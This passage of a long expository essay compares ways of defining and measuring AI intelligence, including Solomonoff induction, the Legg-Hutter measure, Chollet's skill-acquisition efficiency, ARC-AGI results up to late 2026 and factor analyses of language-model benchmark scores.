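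Grau-Moya and colleagues found some experimental support by training networks on the output of randomly generated programs. Larger networks predicted better, and some of what they learned transferred to other tasks. The largest networks matched the optimal predictor on a simpler family of sequences for which that predictor is known. But the proof that training converges on Solomonoff's method assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training will find it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic.

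The argument doesn't show that any existing model is close to the ideal. Training on internet text also weights the sources by how often people write about them rather than by simplicity. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) denies that language models are estimating Solomonoff's predictor. The digits of pi illustrate the distinction. They look random to a purely statistical predictor, which would guess one in ten correctly, but a short program generates them all. But a language model can write such a program when asked, so we can't tell what it can work out over many tokens just from how it predicts the next one.

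A predictor that is close to the ideal on average can still predict badly in some environments. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that a small shortfall in training adds only a small error when averaged over environments as in training. In a rare environment of complexity K, however, the added error can reach the order of the shortfall times 2^K. With a shortfall of 0.01 bits and a complexity of 20 bits, that is about 10,000, whereas the ideal predictor's total error would be on the order of 20. This can happen because a network can mispredict everything after an opening that hardly ever occurs in training while barely raising its average loss.

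Acting on predictions makes this worse. An agent that plans with a learned model chooses which of the model's predictions to rely on, and Suwandi (2026) points out in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that it will favour actions whose results the model wrongly predicts will be good. Records of careful drivers, for example, contain little evidence about driving at 200 kilometres an hour. If a model trained on them predicts that this is safe, a planner looking for the fastest journey will choose it. A low loss on text is very weak evidence that a model avoids errors of this kind.

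The argument also doesn't address how much computing superintelligence would require. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains in intelligence. They call the case for taking current methods to superintelligence "neither complete nor conclusive". The argument gives a reason to think no theoretical barrier rules out the strong scaling claim, but it doesn't show that anyone could obtain enough computing to reach superintelligence.

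### Objections to the measure

Nobody can calculate a Legg-Hutter score exactly. Finding the shortest program for something would require knowing which shorter programs eventually finish, and no general procedure can determine that. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, even though they can only check for some of them. Running an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments could give an estimate of its score, and Legg and Veness set out to build a practical test along these lines in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Another option is to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable version that counts a program's running time as well as its length.

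A more damaging objection is that an agent's score depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This matters little for prediction and compression, because a translator of fixed length can convert one machine's programs into the other's. But the choice of machine can change how agents rank. If a different machine needed 3 bits rather than 2 for the first environment in the table above, the specialist's score would fall to 0.125 and the generalist's to 0.169, putting the generalist ahead.

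Legg and Hutter acknowledged this in 2007 but expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice can make a large difference. They constructed a machine that gives a large weight to a world which behaves normally while the agent follows one particular policy, but gives no further reward once it deviates. An AIXI built on this machine will follow the policy as long as it expects some reward from doing so, so it never learns that deviating would not actually end its rewards. Its score on an ordinary machine can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine.

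These machines can't easily be dismissed as contrived because, as Leike and Hutter report, no one had found a satisfactory way to identify the natural ones. Even if we require programs to translate easily to a trusted machine, we still have to choose which machine to trust. Their result refutes the claim that the measure is objective, and it carries extra weight because Hutter invented AIXI. It does not settle whether all reasonably simple machines would rank practical agents in much the same order.

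A related worry is that average performance over all computable worlds has little to do with success in ours. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the focus on decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting them. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, though, because the "no free lunch" theorem shows that no method beats any other on average when all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this result only because it weights environments unequally.

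They even wonder whether humans would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, given how much of the brain is specialised for human senses. If people did score poorly, most of us would doubt the measure before we doubted human intelligence. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could choose a reference machine that favours environments that interest us. That would make the score more relevant, but it would also require a judgement about which environments matter, and the formula was supposed to avoid such judgements.

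Another problem with AIXI is that it considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of these environments can contain AIXI or another agent like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and share it with others of the same kind. The problem doesn't affect the measure when it is applied to real AI systems, because they are computable and can appear in one another's environments.

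### Limits on any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues list several limits that even a perfect agent would face. Some come from logic. No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever finish, so no superintelligent program could calculate its own Legg-Hutter score exactly. Other problems are solvable in principle but may take too many steps. These limits are less certain because many rest on unproved conjectures. For example, the exponential time hypothesis held that any method for solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, needs time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Such limits also usually concern the hardest cases, and good approximate solutions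 are often much easier to find.

Physics limits the hardware that an intelligence can run on. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a message takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the opposite side of the Earth along its surface. In that time, a processor running at a billion steps a second performs 67 million steps. A superintelligence spread across the planet could think quickly at each site, but communication between distant sites would be slower.

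Even an agent with unlimited computing power is limited by the information it has. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" For the first twelve, saying yes earns the note. Any sensible person will then say yes to the thirteenth, but this time the stranger shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent person who missed the pattern might say no and survive. More intelligence would not have helped, because nothing in the first twelve rounds distinguished this game from a harmless one.

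Getting the missing information often takes time. Researchers can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years unless they can simulate the patients accurately enough to do without it. Weather, economies and living things are hard to simulate that well, and building new equipment also takes time and materials. A superintelligence could choose better experiments and run more of them at once, but it would still have to wait for the results.

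## Intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills

Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on how much reward an agent collects, so a table of stored moves can score almost as well as AIXI. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues that skill alone doesn't show intelligence, because developers can give a system any level of skill at a task they know in advance by using unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. He instead judges a system's intelligence by how little data and built-in knowledge it needs to become good at something new.

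As an example of gaining skill through data, he describes a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and makes the same move. If developers can generate unlimited data from the game, they can store enough situations for the program to play as well as they like. It will still fail when the game changes, because more data doesn't improve the way it generalises. Deep Blue's makers instead produced much of its skill by building in what they knew about chess.

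Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using abilities that would also be useful for many other things. A chess program may have no such abilities, in which case its strength is evidence of its programmers' intelligence. AI researchers sometimes complain that critics stop counting a skill as intelligent once a machine has it. Chollet replies that skill at a single task was never enough to show intelligence, unless the task is learning many others.

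### The definition and its parts

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as a measure of "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. The scope is the set of tasks that count, each with a value for how much we care about it. The other three parts use Kolmogorov complexity. If we call the shortest program that does a task well enough its solution, then:

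- Priors are the share of the solution's information that the system already has before it starts learning the task.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning, divided by the length of the solution.
- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that someone would still have to supply, given the untrained system and the shortest program that handles all the training examples.

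For a single task, the system's score is roughly

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula also allows for the chance that the system never reaches the required skill, and averages the result over the scope.

Suppose that the solution to a new puzzle is 1,000 bits long and that two systems each start with 200 of those bits, so their priors are 0.2. One solves the puzzle after three examples, each of which supplies 200 relevant bits, so its experience is 0.6. The other reaches the same score after three million examples. It absorbs so little from each that an ideal learner in its place could still have gained an average of one bit per example, which makes its experience 3,000. With a generalization difficulty of 0.5 and the same value and skill for both, which we can leave out, they get:

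Three examples: 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.625

Three million examples: 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 3,000) ≈ 0.00017

In practice the slow learner would do even worse. Three million examples would cover nearly every possible case of the puzzle, so a program that handled them all would need hardly any changes to pass the test, and the generalization difficulty would be close to zero. A system with the solution already built in would also score close to zero.

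Chollet argues that finding the simplest rule that fits past data is not enough for intelligence. In his example, a learner sees that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the simplest rules that fits is that positive numbers are true, but the next number, −0.1, is also labeled "true". A longer program that remembers both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly. The example is weaker against Solomonoff's method, which would keep the longer program in its mixture of programs.

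Chollet also rejects a universal scale of intelligence. People can find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple algorithm when asked for the longest route, and they can hardly navigate in four dimensions. He concludes that human intelligence is specialised, and that we should compare machines with it on tasks that matter to people. Anyone using his approach must therefore state which range of tasks they have chosen, whereas a similar choice is implicit in Legg and Hutter's reference machine.

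Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. He meant it mainly as a guide to designing tests. What a language model learned in pretraining counts as a prior, but only as far as it helps with the task at hand. Chollet wants tests to control for prior knowledge about the world, but he regards inborn strategies for learning as part of intelligence. The formula therefore leaves open whether pretraining lowers a model's score by giving it answers or raises the score by teaching it how to learn. Chollet admits that the line between knowledge and learning strategies is subjective, since knowledge also makes learning easier.

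### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published a set of puzzles with the paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has about three worked examples, and each example pairs a coloured input grid with an output grid. In one puzzle, every input grid contains a red object and a blue object, and in the output grid the red object has moved towards the blue one until they touch. The test-taker gets a new input grid and has to construct the output, including its size and the colour of every cell, and the answer is marked wrong if any cell is wrong.

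The puzzles use no words and require only the basic knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that Chollet considers innate in people. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them individually.

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run contests on these tests, and in March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2. The new test has the same format, but its puzzles require several steps of reasoning, such as applying rules in sequence or working out what a shape stands for. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), people take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 for the earlier puzzles.

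ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the aim. To keep the games distinct, the foundation checked whether one program could solve two games and be half the length of two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and a system takes 100, it gets (10 ÷ 100)², or 1 per cent. This is close to Chollet's 2019 suggestion that a better test would measure how much feedback a system needed before it could solve a task reliably. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the score doesn't depend on how long a model thinks between them.

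The foundation had ten people try each game and kept the games that at least two of them finished, so its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games doesn't mean that a typical person would. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, cites a study in which online workers averaged 64 per cent on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles.

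### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Contest entries run offline on limited hardware, but the foundation tests commercial models through their developers' services, so not all the results below are directly comparable.

| Date | System | Test | Score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% | Search through hand-written operations |
| 2024 | Leading contest entry | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | Extra training on each puzzle's examples |
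| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% / 87.5% | Lower / higher computing |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | Released version |
| December 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 54.2% | Highest reasoning setting |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% | Standard |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | Standard |
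| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% / 99.9% | Standard, $26,000 / adapted, $19,000 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% / 100% | Standard / adapted |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | ARC-AGI-3 | 79% | Standard |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Offline |

The first big improvement by a commercial model on ARC-AGI-1 came from reasoning tokens rather than size. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper, base models were still doing poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, more than six years after its release. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that giving it 172 times as much compute raised its score by about 12 points. However, o3 solved almost nothing on ARC-AGI-2.

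Results on the later versions improved faster. The best commercial models went from about 3 per cent to more than half of ARC-AGI-2 within a year. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, listed GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2 per cent in December 2025. Contest entrants, who had to use far cheaper hardware, needed another year to pass that level. On ARC-AGI-3, no leading model reached 1 per cent in March 2026, but GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard set-up with 81.2 per cent, slightly higher than the figure in the table.

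### What the adapted set-up changed

A language model plays these games through a harness, the software that shows it each new grid and passes its action back. The standard harness keeps the notes that the model selects but discards its private reasoning after every action. OpenAI found that the version it examined in July also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A model therefore had to work out much of the game again on every move, with an incomplete record of what it had tried.

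The adapted set-up preserves the private reasoning and summarises a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. Earlier in the year, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported the foundation's analysis of why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so badly. OpenAI's result suggests that lost memory caused at least some of what looked like poor reasoning.

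ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort. They range from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, but from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent in the adapted one, even with reasoning effort set to "none". More reasoning per move evidently helped most when the model could not retain what it had already worked out.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* discounts the higher score because of the gap. That criticism is stronger against a harness that contains strategies for these particular games. In one of the foundation's trials, such a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but the model still scored 0 on another game. The adapted set-up contains nothing about the games, and it is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who can also remember what they were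 thinking a move ago. The standard set-up is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in that set-up too.

### Very small networks

Some of the networks that do well on the puzzles are tiny. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025), which won ARC Prize's top paper award that year, presented the Tiny Recursive Model. The model has about 7 million parameters, whereas DeepSeek's V4-Pro has more than 200,000 times as many. It starts with a draft answer and a block of numbers used as scratch space. A two-layer network updates the scratch space several times, uses it to revise the draft, and then repeats the process, using the same parameters at every step.

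The Tiny Recursive Model solved about 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, better than several large language models of the time. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, roughly matched this with a small network of a more standard design, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules that describe the examples, and it solved 13.33 per cent of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles in about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time each.

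These results show that a network can solve many of the puzzles without hundreds of billions of parameters. A large model's parameters mostly store information unrelated to coloured grids. But the small networks are much weaker evidence against scaling in general, because they can do only this one kind of task, which makes their scope very narrow in Chollet's terms. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained hers on ARC-style puzzles, including many altered copies of each, and on the worked examples from the test puzzles.

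Larger systems also still do better. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters reached 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 87.22 per cent with a language model that had 176 billion parameters before compression. The systems differ in many other ways, and Frieder attributes his result to a combination of design and training choices, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

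### Learned puzzles or a better ability to learn

One explanation for the rising scores is that developers trained their models on many similar puzzles, much as Chollet described. The foundation suspects that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. Because a program can check answers to these puzzles, a model can invent new ones, solve them, and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of such puzzles, few of the private test puzzles would be very different from those the model had practised.

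The foundation found evidence of this kind of exposure in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In one test, the model received the grids as numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours. Its reasoning still used ARC's colour code, with green for 3 and magenta for 6. The model must have been trained on a good deal of ARC material, although the test doesn't show how much this contributed to its score.

The results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to explain this way. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones. In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra beat the median person who completed the level on 96 per cent of levels, measured by number of actions, and on average it used about half as many. It recorded the rules of each game in its notes, in a compact notation of its own, and then used them to plan. The foundation had expected even successful AI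 systems to need to explore much more than people do, and it acknowledges that this was wrong for the leading models.

Frieder's agents also learned during the games. They tested guesses about the rules with a few actions at a time and recorded the confirmed and rejected guesses in files. The model's parameters stayed the same, except for one planned swap to a further-trained version. Chollet's test of efficiency was meant to detect this process, whether or not critics count it as learning.

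Practice could still explain some of the improvement. A developer could train a model on thousands of invented games with the same grid and controls, and the foundation would have difficulty detecting this because it tests commercial models from outside. But such a model would have learned something more general than the games it practised, since it would still have to discover the rules of each private game in a few moves. Under Chollet's definition, that is an increase in intelligence within the scope of such games. The evidence fairly strongly supports this limited increase, but we can infer much less from it about how efficiently the same models learn tasks that don't resemble games or puzzles.

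ARC Prize takes a similar position. It calls GPT-6 Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that the model is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many real-world problems. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The foundation says openly that the gap between AI and people keeps changing and requires new tests as AI improves. Defenders of scaling may see this as unfairly changing the standard.

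In March, the foundation had also argued that models can reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and training can provide exact feedback. Astra's success on games it had not seen before counts against a narrow version of that claim. It does not refute a broader version, because a developer can easily generate games with exact feedback but cannot do the same for most of politics or medicine.

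### What learning efficiency leaves out

Chollet writes that his definition does not capture "all facets of intelligence". For example, it leaves out the use of skills after someone has learned them. Suppose two doctors diagnose equally well, but one needed twice as much relevant experience to learn how. If both started with little prior knowledge, the slower learner would score only about half as high by Chollet's definition. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, by contrast, concerns what a system can do, so a system that needed an enormous amount of data to outperform every scientist would still qualify.

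Efficiency matters more when no such data exist. Developers can collect millions of examples of translation or chess, but not of cures for a disease that nobody has cured. A system that needs many examples to learn could be superhuman in familiar fields and of little use in a new one, unless it could generate its own data through simulations or experiments. This is the strongest reason to consider Chollet's measure when judging whether scaling could produce superintelligence across nearly all domains.

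The formula also measures only how efficiently a system uses information. Chollet notes that one could add computing, time, energy or risk, and the choice would change some comparisons considerably. GPT-6 Astra used actions more efficiently than the typical successful human tester, but its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

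It is also unclear whether the tests predict performance at anything else. Chollet listed this among ARC's weaknesses in 2019, because nobody had compared ARC scores with performance at other tasks. Faisal reports that the foundation now thinks success at its games depends on the same abilities as AI's recent mathematical proofs, including that of the Riemann hypothesis. That is plausible, since both require setting goals, planning and remembering what has failed. But the same companies were improving their models in many ways at once, so performance at both would probably have risen even if the underlying abilities were largely separate.

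## Whether intelligence is one quantity, and whether knowledge and reasoning separate

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who scored high on one mental test usually scored high on others too. Psychologists have kept finding this pattern, which they call the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

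Spearman thought every test draws partly on a single general ability. If AI systems work similarly, scaling that makes a model better at some tasks should make it better at nearly all of them. If tests instead draw on many separate abilities, developers may have to work on each one.

### How factor analysis finds a general factor

Spearman called the general ability g. His method, factor analysis, estimates how strongly each test would have to depend on g to produce the correlations that researchers observe. The strength of that dependence is the test's loading. If two tests have nothing in common except g, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for rotating shapes, the correlations are:

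Vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

Vocabulary and shapes: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

Arithmetic and shapes: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Researchers work out the loadings from the correlations. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64, 49 and 36 per cent, or about 50 per cent on average. In real human data, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent.

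The general factor changes little with the choice of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlated above 0.95. The factor also predicts people's results at school and at work. However, Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it, and only the pattern is well established.

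The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern can appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25, which gives them a correlation of about 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5. Factor analysis would then find a strong general factor, although no single ability in this mind corresponds to it.

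### Rival accounts of human abilities

Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, argued in 1938 that people have about seven separate primary abilities, including verbal comprehension, skill with numbers, memory and reasoning. He could reach a different conclusion from Spearman with the same kind of data because a set of correlations can be divided into factors in many mathematically equivalent ways. But people who were strong in one of Thurstone's abilities tended to be strong in the others too, so a general factor reappeared in the correlations between the abilities.

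John Carroll combined the two views in 1993, after reanalysing more than 460 sets of test scores. He put g at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and crystallized knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. Psychologists later merged his scheme with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most designers of intelligence tests now follow. Horn himself did not believe in g. The hierarchy is useful to people on both sides of that dispute because it describes which scores go together, whatever the cause.

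In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, the theory that abilities become correlated because they help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. Two abilities could therefore start out unrelated and become closely correlated by adulthood. According to another theory, process overlap, many tests rely on the same few processes, such as keeping information in mind, so a weakness in one process lowers many scores.

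These theories are hard to tell apart with test scores alone, since all of them predict positive correlations between tests. Psychologists also can't enlarge a person's brain while keeping their upbringing the same to see which scores improve. AI developers can run a similar experiment by training a larger language model on the same data.

### The same analyses on language models

Several researchers have run these analyses on AI models instead of people, using benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, instead of mental tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used 29 models with between 0.4 and 530 billion parameters. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used 4,395 models from a later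 version of the same leaderboard. Krakauer used only 19 models, but included commercial ones and tracked how the pattern changed over time.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors, with 33, 31 and 17% of the variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | One general factor, with 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | Five factors, the largest with 72% of what they jointly explain |
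| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | not given for this set | One main component, with 90% |

All four studies found mostly or entirely positive correlations, generally stronger than those in people. Some of the difference comes from the tests. Ilić and Gignac point out that models don't get tired, so researchers can give them hundreds of questions and get more reliable scores. Their tests also covered a narrower range than a human battery and included no spatial tasks.

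The studies disagree about how many abilities lie behind the scores. Burnell and colleagues interpret their three factors as comprehension, reasoning and basic text prediction. The comprehension factor included recalling facts from Wikipedia, while the reasoning factor included mathematics problems. But 29 language models are very few for an analysis of 27 tests, and the statistical model fitted the data poorly. Ilić and Gignac expected four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, including fluid reasoning and specialised knowledge. That four-ability model produced impossible results (negative variances), so they settled on a general factor plus a weaker one for knowledge and reading.

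Kearns argues that the general factor largely reflects model size. Larger models do better on most benchmarks, so size alone could make unrelated skills look like one ability. When he included the number of parameters in his statistical model, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the jointly explained variation.

His own results support this conclusion less than he suggests. Besides adding size to the analysis, he assumed that scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. With the curve but without size, he got almost the same three factors (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so the curve broke up the dominant factor, not the allowance for size. When he removed the effect of size from the scores directly, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as in people.

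It is also odd to treat model size as a mere distortion. If adding parameters makes a model better at many different tasks, size is a cause of general ability, and removing its effect also removes some of that ability. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between parameter count and the general factor, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters, so most of the variation in general ability must come from something else, such as the training data.

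A more serious problem is that the models are not a random sample. Newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, and as Epoch AI notes, comparing models released years apart pushes the correlations up. Krakauer therefore analysed models from different periods separately. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the main component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation on four benchmarks. After reasoning models arrived in September 2024, it accounted for 64 per cent, and a second component appeared that roughly separated long reasoning from broad recall. One would expect this if reasoning tokens improve some abilities much more than others, but the two figures come from only eight and four models respectively.

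### Putting all models on one scale

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. Two models from different years may never have been tested on the same useful benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a method called benchmark stitching. If models A and B were tested on one benchmark, and models B and C on another, the results for B allow a comparison of A with C. With enough such overlaps, every model and benchmark can go on the same scale.

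Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. They estimated GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o would score 33 per cent and GPT-5 would score 88 per cent. On one with a difficulty of 0 and the same slope, both would score over 99 per cent, so it could hardly distinguish them.

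Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variation. They concede that no single number can fully capture what a model can do, and some of the errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images, which suggests that the company had concentrated on code.

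Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for the best models without reasoning. The index doesn't seem to depend much on the choice of benchmarks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95, across 118 model versions, between this index and one built from different benchmarks, much like the agreement between human test batteries.

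Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons why one number summarizes benchmark scores so well. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance at everything, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Spearman and Thomson had a similar disagreement about human intelligence.

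The essay finds weak evidence for the contingent world. After general capability, the next largest pattern in the scores is strong performance as an agent combined with weak performance in vision and advanced mathematics. The essay calls this pattern "Claudiness" because the five models that show it most strongly are all versions of Claude, but it is barely distinguishable from noise. The essay finds a better clue in developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries. They would have less reason to spend this money if models improved across the board without it.

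Scaling could keep working in the contingent world, but every improvement would need its own data and computing. Developers can buy those for skills that people already have. A superintelligence would need some abilities that nobody has, and developers would find it much harder to buy the data and computing for those.

### Scoring ten abilities separately

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. This is a stricter standard than matching a typical person. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, adapt tasks from human tests for each, and give each ability a tenth of the total. These are the scores out of 10:

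| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so we can infer little about current systems from the scores. A total score can also hide a serious gap. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which includes remembering a user's corrections and recalling a story later. A model with the same zero but full marks for everything else would score 90 per cent overall, even though it would forget each day's work.

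The equal weights are also a matter of judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to reward breadth, but the theory doesn't establish that hearing matters as much as reasoning. It is also unclear whether human categories suit language models, since Ilić and Gignac could not make a version of them fit. Hendrycks and colleagues have a reasonable answer, which is that they are asking whether a machine has the abilities people have, however its own abilities are organised.

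The score reaches its maximum too early to measure progress towards superintelligence. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so the models that have since proved famous conjectures could not score higher.

### Whether reasoning can do without stored facts

GPT-4 scored 8 for knowledge and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 scored only slightly higher for knowledge but far higher for reasoning. So a model can have a great deal of knowledge without much ability to reason about new problems. It is harder to say whether a model can reason well with little knowledge, and the answer matters more for deciding what to scale.

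Small reasoning models provide some evidence. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, with about 21 and 117 billion parameters. At their highest reasoning settings and without tools, OpenAI reported these results:

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.7% | 92.5% |
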